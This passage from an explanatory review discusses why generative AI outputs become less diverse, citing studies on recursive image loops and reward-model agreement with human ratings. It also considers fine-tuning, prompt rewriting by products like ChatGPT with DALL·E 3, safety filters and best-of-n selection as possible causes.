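Two other studies examine how individual loops behave. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the CLIP similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75 from the second round. This shows that each loop settles quickly, but not that different loops settle on similar pictures. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started loops from photographs of six subjects. By the tenth round, fewer than 40% of the loops that began with a toilet still showed one, and fire hydrants disappeared similarly. The other four subjects persisted more often, so how much of its original content a loop loses depends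 on the starting subject.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

Without the untuned model, researchers can't separate the effect of preference fine-tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning, which accounted for the whole net loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think. Branwen argues that even models without RLHF can pick up ChatGPT's tendencies if developers train them on its outputs. Jiang and colleagues list such synthetic data and shared data sources as possible reasons different companies' models resemble one another, but don't test either.

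They did examine the scores that guide training and selection. For 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers. Reward models agreed less well with the average human rating among answers of similar quality, which could lead training or best-of-n to favour one of several equally good answers. But agreement inevitably drops somewhat when the answers differ less. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random error, and the two have the same standard deviation. The score's correlation with quality is 0.71, but it falls to 0.45 among answers whose quality has half that standard deviation, even though the scorer has no bias towards any kind of answer.

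A product also includes software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, rewrote users' prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3. If a product expands "a dog" into "a golden retriever in a sunny park" and uses that description for all four pictures, they will be more alike than if the generator had received the original prompt. Writing a new description for each picture may make them more varied. Safety filters can remove some kinds of output, and companies may change guidance or temperature settings without telling users.

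The company may also use best-of-n selection. An outside observer would see the same narrow range of outputs whether it came from selection, fine-tuning, or both.
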